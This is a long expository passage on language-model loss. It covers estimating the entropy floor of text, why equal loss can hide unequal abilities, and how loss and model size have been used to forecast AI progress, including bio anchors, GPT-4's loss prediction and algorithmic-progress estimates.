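| | Bits per byte | Gap to the working floor | Gap as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
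| Working floor | 0.593 | | |
| Kimi K2 | 0.638 | 0.044 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.682 | 0.089 | 13% |

On FineWeb-Edu, Kimi K2 has the lower loss, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on the 2026 web pages. Anyone can download FineWeb-Edu, so Kimi K2 may have been trained on more of the test text, in which case its loss would not be a valid upper limit on the entropy. As with the web pages, whether there is any gap between the better model's loss and the floor depends on the extrapolation used to estimate the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated their calculations with the floor set at Kimi K2's loss, which makes its gap zero.

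The figures of 0.593 and 0.458 also cannot show how much the extra context helped, because they come from different text.

### How far back context helps

Other studies besides Shannon's have found that the entropy of English falls as context grows. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) reports that it falls from 4.4 bits per character for single characters to less than 1 bit per character for long blocks. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* estimates about one bit per letter with a context of about a hundred letters, and notes that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further. *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English* found correlations between characters up to about 1,000 positions apart in two books.

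Cagnetta and colleagues used this dependence to explain why loss falls as training text grows. They start from the fact that tokens are less strongly related the farther apart they are. To learn that a token affects another one 50 places later, a model must see enough text to distinguish the relationship from chance. More text therefore lets the model use context from farther back, and its loss falls toward the entropy for that longer context.

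Each step has a simple formula. The strength of the relationship falls with distance n as n^(−β), and the random error in measuring it falls with the number of training tokens P as P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the greatest useful distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). The entropy approaches its long-context limit as n^(−γ). Combining these gives

loss − limit ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

All the quantities in the exponent can be measured from text, although estimating γ also requires trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues did this for their machine-written stories, a collection called TinyStories, and for Wikipedia articles:

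| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| γ (how fast entropy falls with context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (how fast relationships weaken with distance) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent for loss against training text | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Increase in useful context from ten times the text | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Reduction in loss above the limit from ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

The losses of their trained models fell at close to the predicted rates, which is impressive because they did not adjust the exponents to fit those losses. This agreement supports a theory of how fast loss falls, but it doesn't give a value for the limit. They compared losses at different context lengths without first subtracting a limit, and the data didn't require one over a few tens of tokens. On Wikipedia, the relationships between tokens also began to weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens,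 so the exponents may not hold much beyond that.

If they did hold, the floors for 2026 web text could still fall considerably with longer context. Increasing the context from 1,024 tokens to 100,000, which many current models accept, would close about 70% of the gap between the entropy at 1,024 tokens and its limit. Few web pages are that long, so the benefit would mostly be for books, large programs and long records. A loss curve can therefore flatten well above the limit for long texts because the models have used all the available context.

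Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used large language models to look for long-range structure in English from several sources, including Wikipedia and BBC news. The BBC articles have dates, so the researchers could test models on articles published too late to be in the training data.

Cagnetta and colleagues object that these models were tested on different collections from those they trained on, so their losses cannot be expected to converge to the entropy of the training text. For the same reason, the losses are not guaranteed to converge to the entropy of the test text. The objection also applies to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' floor, since none of their models trained on web pages from August 2026. A measured loss is still an upper limit on the entropy of the test text, because this holds for any valid predictor on new text, whatever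 it trained on. Testing on separate text avoids memorization but loses the guarantee of convergence, and no study at the scale of current models has avoided memorization while keeping that guarantee.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, plotted models' losses at each position in human-written text, after an opening of 128 tokens, and found that the losses stayed mostly constant or fell slightly. This seems to conflict with a steady benefit from context. One possible explanation is that writers introduce more new information as a text goes on, which offsets the help from the earlier part. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to keep the predicted passage fixed and change only how much of the preceding text the model sees.

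### Why a calibrated model cannot reveal the floor

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% come next 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a fully calibrated model's loss equals the average entropy of its own predictions. This average measures the model's uncertainty, which may differ from the entropy of the text.

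Suppose a text contains two equally common kinds of sentence, one always ending in "blue" and the other always ending in "clear", and an earlier word shows which kind it is. A model that ignores the earlier word gives each ending a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, because each ending occurs half the time. Its loss on the ending and the entropy of its prediction are both 1 bit. The entropy of the ending given the context is zero, so all of that loss is reducible, but this cannot be determined from the model's probabilities alone.

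The general relation for a calibrated model is

entropy of its predictions = entropy of the text + information in the context that the model misses

Calibration gives the left side of the equation but doesn't show how it divides between the two terms on the right. It does rule out systematic overconfidence or underconfidence as an explanation for a high loss. Adjusting the probabilities of such a model could lower its loss without using any more information from the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried such adjustments on 45 public models, and the loss fell by less than 0.34% in every case, though other adjustments might reduce it more. To get much closer to the lowest possible loss, these models would probably have to learn more from the context.

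Another idea for estimating the entropy of human text is to let a model write freely and measure the entropy of its output. The two would match if the model's writing were statistically identical to human writing. Cao and colleagues tested this with base models, trained only to predict text, from four families with up to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a human text and had it continue. The entropy started close to the model's loss on human text but rose as the continuation grew longer. Small errors accumulate because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next one. An unusual word can lead to text unlike anything in the training data, where the model is even less certain.

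Larger models had almost the same problem. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the excess entropy fell roughly in proportion to model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large had only about 11% less. For computer code, a model ten times as large had about half as much. Further training to follow instructions lowers the entropy of a model's writing but raises its loss on human text, and in the largest models the entropy ends up below the loss. The entropy of a model's writing can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how its developers trained it and how much text it has already generated.

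## Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Two language models with the same loss could have different abilities, just as a language model can have a lower loss than a person and still be worse at reasoning. Among models trained on the same text, this seems to happen less often than one might expect, and loss predicts test scores much better than parameter count does. Loss predicts scores less well when the training data differ, and poorly once developers have trained a model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

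### One curve for three sizes of model

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, up to 3 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. They gave every copy twelve tests, six in each language, and plotted the scores against training loss.

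On each test, the points from all three models fell on one curve. Parameter count could not have predicted these scores, because each model kept improving while its size stayed the same. Size still matters, since a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 32-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 40 billion tokens, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model after about 1.6 trillion. The formula describes a different collection of text, so these figures are only illustrative. If Du and colleagues are right, the two models would do about equally well on the tests at that loss.

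Any test score that rises steadily during training will correlate with loss, so the correlation within one run is weak evidence. The overlap between the curves of models of different sizes is stronger evidence, and Du and colleagues checked it by training 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. On each test, these models also largely shared one curve of score against loss. So did most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The exception was the largest LLaMA, which, during the first tenth of its training, scored below smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspected that smoothing in the published graphs caused the gap.

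On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in each language, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

This definition explains why such abilities had seemed to appear at a certain size. When researchers train every model on the same number of tokens, the loss depends on size alone, through the power law plus a constant that Henighan and colleagues used. The loss then falls below a threshold η when

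N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With more training text, a smaller model can cross the same threshold.

Some researchers had argued that sudden improvements come from how tests are marked. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 70% to 80% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. To test this explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the exams by the probability the model gave to the right option, and by the Brier score, a measure of squared error that equals 0.75 when four options are given equal probability. By both measures, the models still did no better than guessing until the loss approached 2.2, so marking can't account for the threshold on these exams.

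The threshold is specific to one tokenizer and one mixture of text, and it could not be seen in the loss curve beforehand. A developer who correctly predicts the next model's loss may therefore still not know which abilities that model will have.

### Comparing models from different developers

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether loss also predicts scores among models with different tokenizers, designs and training data. They collected 31 public base models and 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each subject, they measured loss on recent text of a similar kind: web pages for knowledge, Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. They gave every model the same 1,900-token context and reported loss in bits per character so that tokenizers would matter less.

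Average scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93 across all the tests and about −0.95 within each subject, where −1 would be a perfect line. The models' average scores typically lay 3.1 percentage points from the line. If those deviations were independent and roughly normal, two models with identical loss would differ by about 3.5 points on average. Part of that difference is noise, because rewording a prompt can move a score by several points. Loss can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one but is a poor way to choose between models of similar strength.

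The result also depended on measuring loss on text that matched the test. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code, the correlation was much weaker. For the MMLU exam questions, it was slightly weaker with web pages (−0.89) than with textbooks (−0.93). Huang and colleagues call the linear relationship "a universal principle", which claims too much if the relationship weakens whenever the text and the test don't match.

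Models from a few developers did not fit the line. Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their loss predicted. Huang and colleagues left them out of that calculation after finding signs that the training data had included test questions. DeepSeek's programming models also consistently scored above the line. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models' training data had resembled the tests, but had no reliable way to check. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) raises a broader doubt about programming, because earlier work had treated code like ordinary language even though code follows strict formal rules.

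### Average scores and single tasks

For a developer, the practical use of loss is to predict how a large model will perform before paying to train it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three collections of web text and between 5 and 640 training tokens per parameter. First they predicted a large model's loss from smaller ones, then they converted the loss to an average error rate with the formula

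error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted numbers. At high loss the last term almost vanishes and the error stays near ε, the rate for a model that has learned nothing useful. As the loss falls, the term grows and the error drops.

The table shows how far off the predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were, as a percentage of the actual error rate. The predictions came from smaller runs that used about a twentieth of the compute.

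| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 80% | 29% | 15% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 26% | 5% | 14% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 82% | 26% | 17% |

If a model gets 40% of questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the formula predicted either 72% or 8%. The formula therefore predicted the average across tasks very well but was sometimes useless for a single task.

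Even the figure for the average should be treated with some caution. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a 154-million-parameter model already scored at least 10 points above chance. This excluded tasks where ability appears only at lower loss, which are the hardest to predict. The forecast also relied on one fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters. Without it in the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

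Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on predictions of downstream task performance in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. On some tasks, scores fall as models get larger, and on others they fall before rising.

Loss can still be informative in the remaining 61%. The exam scores that Du and colleagues measured, for example, stay flat and then climb, so a straight line would fit them badly even though models with equal loss scored alike. But the 39% figure means a developer can't assume that a simple curve fitted to small models will correctly predict a large model's score.

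### How an average hides an ability

A test score depends on the model's loss on the answer, given the question. If that loss is ℓ nats, the model gives the answer a probability of exp(−ℓ). The held-out loss also averages over all the other tokens, which can outnumber the answers by hundreds to one.

Suppose a held-out text has 1,000 tokens, and two of them are the results of sums. A model has a loss of 2.0 nats on each ordinary token and 3.0 on each result. Two further versions of the model improve in different ways:

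| Model | Loss on each of 998 ordinary tokens | Loss on each of 2 results | Average loss | Probability of the right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.000 | 3.0 | 2.002 | 5% |
| Learns more stock phrases | 1.994 | 3.0 | 1.996 | 5% |
| Learns arithmetic | 2.000 | 0.1 | 1.996 | 90% |

The last two models have the same loss, but only one can add. Their loss is only 0.006 nats lower than the original's, less than a third of the typical difference between training runs that differ only in random seed. If the model that learned arithmetic had become 0.01 nats worse on ordinary tokens, its overall loss would have risen.

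In practice, the average loss is a better guide to a model's abilities than this example suggests, probably because models trained on the same mixture learn things in much the same order. Models that reach the same loss on that mixture have then usually learned the same things.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how much useful information is lost by averaging loss over tokens. They trained a small neural network to forecast language models' scores on 66 tasks, using the records of 144 training runs. The network's inputs were a model's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens. For comparison, they used the common method of fitting an S-shaped curve for each task to predict the score from average loss. They even gave this curve the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would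 have to estimate.

The curve was off by 3.56 percentage points on average and the network by 1.99. When the task was to say which of two runs would finish with the higher score, the network was right 77% of the time and the curve 64%. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the network that saw less. These are the average errors, in percentage points, on two of the tasks:

| Method | Information used | HellaSwag | MMLU |
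|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | true average loss | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Network | early scores only | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Network | early scores and average probability | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Network | early scores and individual token probabilities | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Averaging the token probabilities discards useful information, since using them individually nearly halved the error on HellaSwag, while using their average increased it. But Hu and colleagues attribute only about 10% of the overall improvement to the token probabilities, and the rest to seeing the model's early scores and not assuming a fixed curve. Forecasters who have a model's early test results apparently gain little from also knowing its loss.

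The comparison put the S-shaped curve at a disadvantage because a single curve for each task had to fit models trained on 24 collections of text. Unlike its average loss, a model's early scores show how effective its own training data is.

### Equal loss from different training data

Models with equal loss on one kind of text can have different losses on another if their training data differed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) plots one loss against the other. Changing the training data shifted the curves substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually made a minor difference, and changing the network design made very little.

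*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays fixed, even if the size, settings, design and tokenizer change. This conclusion reconciles much of the evidence. Du and colleagues kept the data fixed and found that a single curve related loss to score on each test. Huang and colleagues did not keep the data fixed, but their general-purpose models had probably trained on broadly similar web text, and they suspected that the programming models that didn't fit the trend had unusual training data.

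Even models trained on the same data may have equal loss and unequal abilities. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser mixture-of-experts models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with equal loss, so design can matter for some abilities. Among Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 models, which differed only in their tokenizers, bits per byte showed little correlation with test scores. Perhaps the tokenizers affected the models' abilities so little that most of the differences in scores were due to chance.

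Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the problem by not using loss. They analyzed the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests to find the few underlying scales that best explain those scores. One scale, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. Within each family, general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but the rate varied widely between families. Ten times the compute added 0.52 to the general capability score of Meta's Llama 2 models and 0.13 to that of its older OPT models, so compute, like loss, is most informative within a family.

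### Equal loss from different networks

Even two models with the same data and design can have equal loss and differ in what they have learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) with small models that fill in missing tokens. They generated the training text from artificial grammars and other known sources, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for one grammar.

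They trained a model with 235 million parameters on this text in the usual way, and another with an added objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks without raising its loss. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier to recover parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal representation.

| Source of the representation | Loss | Task A | Task B |
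|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Model trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The exact probabilities, with no trained network | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row has a perfect loss and the worst scores, so a model can evidently assign the right probabilities without representing the structure that produced them.

Liu and colleagues also found differences in transfer among normally trained models, though smaller than those seen when a model is deliberately trained to transfer badly. On three kinds of generated text, larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points. Models also kept improving at downstream tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

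The researchers' explanation is that many settings of the weights produce the same predictions, and random variation in training pushes the weights toward "flat" settings, where a small change barely affects the loss. On their measure of curvature, where lower is flatter, the normal model scored 8.0 and the deliberately damaged one 19.3. A larger network has more of these equivalent settings, so training can reach a flatter one.

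Du and colleagues replied that this applies only near the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. The normally trained model in the table was within 0.3% of the minimum. By recent estimates, between 0% and 22% of the best current models' loss on web pages is above the minimum, so the reply is less secure than it was in 2024. A better reply is that two models with identical predictions on every text would answer every prompt identically. The hidden difference could then matter only if someone trained the models further, but developers do this with nearly all the models that people use.

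### Training and reasoning after the base model

After a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this can raise scores on the exams and math problems for which they found a loss threshold. It can also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Suppose that a question on the web is followed by its answer 40% of the time and by another question 60% of the time, as in a list of quiz questions. A base model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.67 nats on what comes next. An assistant should nearly always answer, so after tuning, the model assigns a 95% probability to an answer. Its loss on the web text rises to 1.82 nats, although it is now far more useful to someone who asks a question. Cao and colleagues measured the same rise in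 loss in real models in 2025.

Reinforcement learning moves a model further from text prediction. The model writes its own answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had made R1-Zero by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. The training did not reward predicting ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect that loss on such text fell. The parameter count stayed the same, and neither measure would have shown the improvement.

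Longer reasoning can raise scores without changing the weights. Suppose a model gets a multiplication problem right 10% of the time when it answers immediately, but can carry out each of four written steps correctly 95% of the time. If it writes the steps down, it gets the answer right about 81% of the time. Its held-out loss is the same in both cases because it is the same model. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher on reasoning tests when it wrote more. R1-Zero also gained from repeated attempts, reaching about 87% on the AIME when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

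### Is loss only for comparing base models?

Supporters of loss can reply that it was meant only to compare base models. Huang and colleagues left out tuned models because they are no longer trained to predict arbitrary text. They also cite a common belief that models acquire most of their abilities while learning to predict text and that later training changes these abilities relatively little. If so, a lower base loss should still lead to a better finished model.

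Huang and colleagues mention an earlier study, limited to LLaMA models, in which models with lower loss were better at mathematics after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger models would gain from writing out their reasoning or from taking the most common of several answers. They used standard test scores instead of loss, but the result suggests that these gains depend predictably on what the base model can already do.

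The reply is strongest within one laboratory, where a team that compares base models trained on the same data, and plans to give each the same further training, can reasonably prefer the one with the lowest loss. But Gadre and colleagues did not study what happens after further training, and they describe the lasting benefit of overtraining a base model as an open question. The experiments of Liu and colleagues also give reason for caution, because their equal-loss models differed in how useful they were for learning something else, which is what a developer wants from a base model.

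Anyone who makes this reply concedes most of the point about the systems that people use. R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3's base model and solved more than four times as many competition problems as that model did. A comparison of base losses would not distinguish the two. In early 2024, before developers had published results like these, it was easier to believe that later training adds relatively little.

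## Forecasts of AI progress built on size and on loss

Forecasters have used both size and loss to estimate when AI will gain abilities that no existing system has. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s relied on size. It assumed that a model able to transform the economy would do about as much computation as a human brain, and estimated the model's parameter count from that. Forecasts based on loss have succeeded over short ranges. Over longer ranges, they also need an estimate of how far loss can still fall and an assumption about what a model with a given loss can do.

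### From the brain to a parameter count

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on what she called biological anchors. She estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

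Her main method starts from the brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary from 2022, describes these steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations the brain performs per second.
2. Assume that a transformative model performs about as many per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words.
3. Assume that the model has the same ratio of parameters to operations as the neural networks of 2020. This gives its parameter count.
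4. Use scaling laws to estimate how much training data a model of that size needs.
5. Multiply the amount of data by the operations needed to process it.

The fourth step also depends on the "horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ training examples. Training takes 10³² operations if each example lasts 100 subjective seconds, and 10³⁵ if each lasts 100,000 subjective seconds, or about a day.

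Cotra combined three versions of this method with three other anchors:

| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
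| All neural activity in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were much too low. After adding forecasts of spending, computing prices and better algorithms, she put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### What weakened the parameter step

Cotra's central assumption was that training data should grow as parameter count to the power 0.8. Chinchilla implied that the two should grow in proportion. A commenter in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a LessWrong discussion of the Chinchilla paper, calculated that a model 100,000 times as large as existing ones would need 10 times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. Another commenter noted that Cotra had allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1, so the change was smaller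 than it first appeared.

The discussion also raised a problem with how Cotra's method handles Chinchilla, which beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. That result ought to bring a forecast of capable AI forward. But as one commenter wrote of the method, "It's always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'". The method fixes the parameter count by reference to the brain, so learning that each parameter needs more text pushes the date back.

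Mixture-of-experts models weaken the third step, which assumes a stable ratio between parameters and computation. A model as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro that ran at the brain's rate of computation would have 33 times as many total parameters as a dense model running at the same rate. By Cotra's exponent, it would need about 16 times as much data as the dense model if data requirements depended on total parameters, and the same amount if they depended on active parameters.

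*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the forecast's late date to its estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how efficiently training uses compute. The parameter step was therefore probably not the cause. Cotra had assumed algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, and later data suggested 200%. Over ten years, the first rate makes compute 14 times as effective and the second 59,000 times.

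Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not optimize for it directly. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. In 2025 the forecaster John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, and the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

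The retrospective also argues that Cotra's anchors fit both the progress AI has made and the progress that seems to remain. This is weak support for the parameter step, because nobody has trained a transformative model and measured the compute required.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was much narrower. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, from March 2023, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, using up to 10,000 times less compute. It measured their loss on its own unpublished code, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law in compute plus a constant, the form that Henighan and colleagues had used. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this formula to predict the final loss without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate.

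This was an impressive result under favorable conditions. OpenAI controlled the design, the training data and the test text, so compute was the main difference between the small models and the large one. The forecast could also succeed with a somewhat wrong value for the constant, because that error matters much less over this range than in a longer extrapolation.

The formula did not predict what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI made a separate forecast for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into groups by difficulty and predicted the average logarithm of the success rate in each group. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

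OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were hard to forecast. On one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision given the odds, whatever its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Measuring better algorithms at equal loss

OpenAI's formula applies to a single training method, but over several years developers find methods that reach the same loss with less compute. Cotra underestimated this kind of progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published losses to measure how fast this progress was.

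They collected results for more than 400 language models on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank. About 231 came with the necessary information: perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and data. The formula treats a model published later as if it had more parameters and training text than it really did. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two gains multiply. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

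The formula has no constant for irreducible loss because the data were too poor to estimate one. Ho and colleagues report that including one made little difference to the estimated halving time. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, and the NeurIPS version from that December both give a halving time of about 8 months. The first gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS version gives 2 to 22 months, which Ho and colleagues call a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the text. The wider interval comes from pooling estimates from many versions of the formula. Their preferred version of the formula alone gives 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

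The difference is enormous when compounded over the nine years from 2014 to 2023:

| Halving time | Reduction in compute needed over nine years |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 million billion times |
| 5 months | 3 million times |
| 8 months | 12,000 times |
| 14 months | 210 times |
| 22 months | 30 times |

Ho and colleagues were themselves skeptical of the fastest rates. Their central estimate, before rounding, implies that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so they attribute more of the progress to larger training runs than to better algorithms.

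The estimate of 200% a year used to correct Cotra's forecast probably comes from this work, since compute that becomes three times as effective each year implies a halving time of 7.6 months. If so, it has the same weaknesses as the loss data. Newer models have also had more chances to train on the Wikipedia articles used in the test, and any resulting reduction in loss would be mistaken for an improvement in algorithms.

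### Savings that depend on scale

Using a single halving time means assuming that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues warned that this is often untrue. For example, LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. No pair of models in their data showed a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one, so the 22,000 figure comes from extending a trend.

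The compute saved by a new design can grow with scale, even without further invention. Suppose an old and a new design have the same loss at some small amount of compute. Beyond that point, the old design's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.04 and the new one's as compute to the power −0.05. The old design needs 100,000 times the starting compute to match the new one at 10,000 times, so the new design saves a factor of 10. At 100 million times the starting compute, it saves a factor of 100.

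Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a 10-fold saving. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated that advantage to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the switch to transformers.

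The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues also find a large saving in compute at the scale of leading models, though they interpret it differently. If much of that saving came from one design change that helps more as compute grows, forecasters should not expect an equal saving every 8 months regardless of how much compute is used. Slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and developers of small models would already have gained much less than the average suggests.

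### How much text a judge needs

Even a perfect forecast of loss has to be translated into a forecast of ability. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to do this that became known as the Direct Approach. It measures ability by how long a passage a model could write that would still pass for a person's, rather than by whether the model predicts text better than a person, which even GPT-3 apparently did.

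Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds and knows the probability that each would write any given token. If a token is twice as likely to come from a person, the odds in favor of a person double. On human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of loss minus entropy at each token, which is the model's reducible loss. The average number of tokens the judge needs is therefore approximately

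tokens = ln(required odds) / (loss − floor)

For odds of ten to one, the logarithm is 2.30. If the model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the floor, the judge needs about 230 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Halving that gap would double the number of tokens needed.

Real readers don't know these probabilities and miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a "slowdown" factor that multiplies the amount of text needed. Colleagues' guesses at its value put most of the probability between about 10 and 290. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimated it at 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then said whether their partner was human. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time. Liu's estimate assumes that the Chinchilla formula gives the right loss for the models in the game.

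| Gap above the floor (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens with a slowdown of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (Liu's estimate for GPT-4) | 16 | 160 |
| 0.023 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 2,300 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 23,000 |

To connect their forecast to ability, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model that can't be told apart from an expert is at least as competent as one. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, the model must play about as well as a grandmaster, because few games last that long. The reverse does not hold, since a program can play brilliantly in an obviously inhuman style, so they describe the resulting compute requirement as a soft upper bound.

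### From a loss target to a date

Under the published Chinchilla formula, 100 times as much compute halves the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss, and so doubles the length of text over which the model can pass for a person. Liu estimated that GPT-4 could do this for about 150 words. Reaching the 4,000 words of a typical scientific paper would take about 2 billion times as much compute, which Liu estimated would cost 200 years of the world's economic output. He concluded that the first AI to match human scientists would not be a scaled-up GPT.

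The conclusion depends on holding algorithms and prices fixed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, has recently grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. If that continued, a 2-billion-fold increase would take about nine years. The conclusion also depends on the exponents. With the refitted Chinchilla formula, which Besiroglu helped produce a year after the Direct Approach, the same reduction in the gap takes about 100 million times as much compute.

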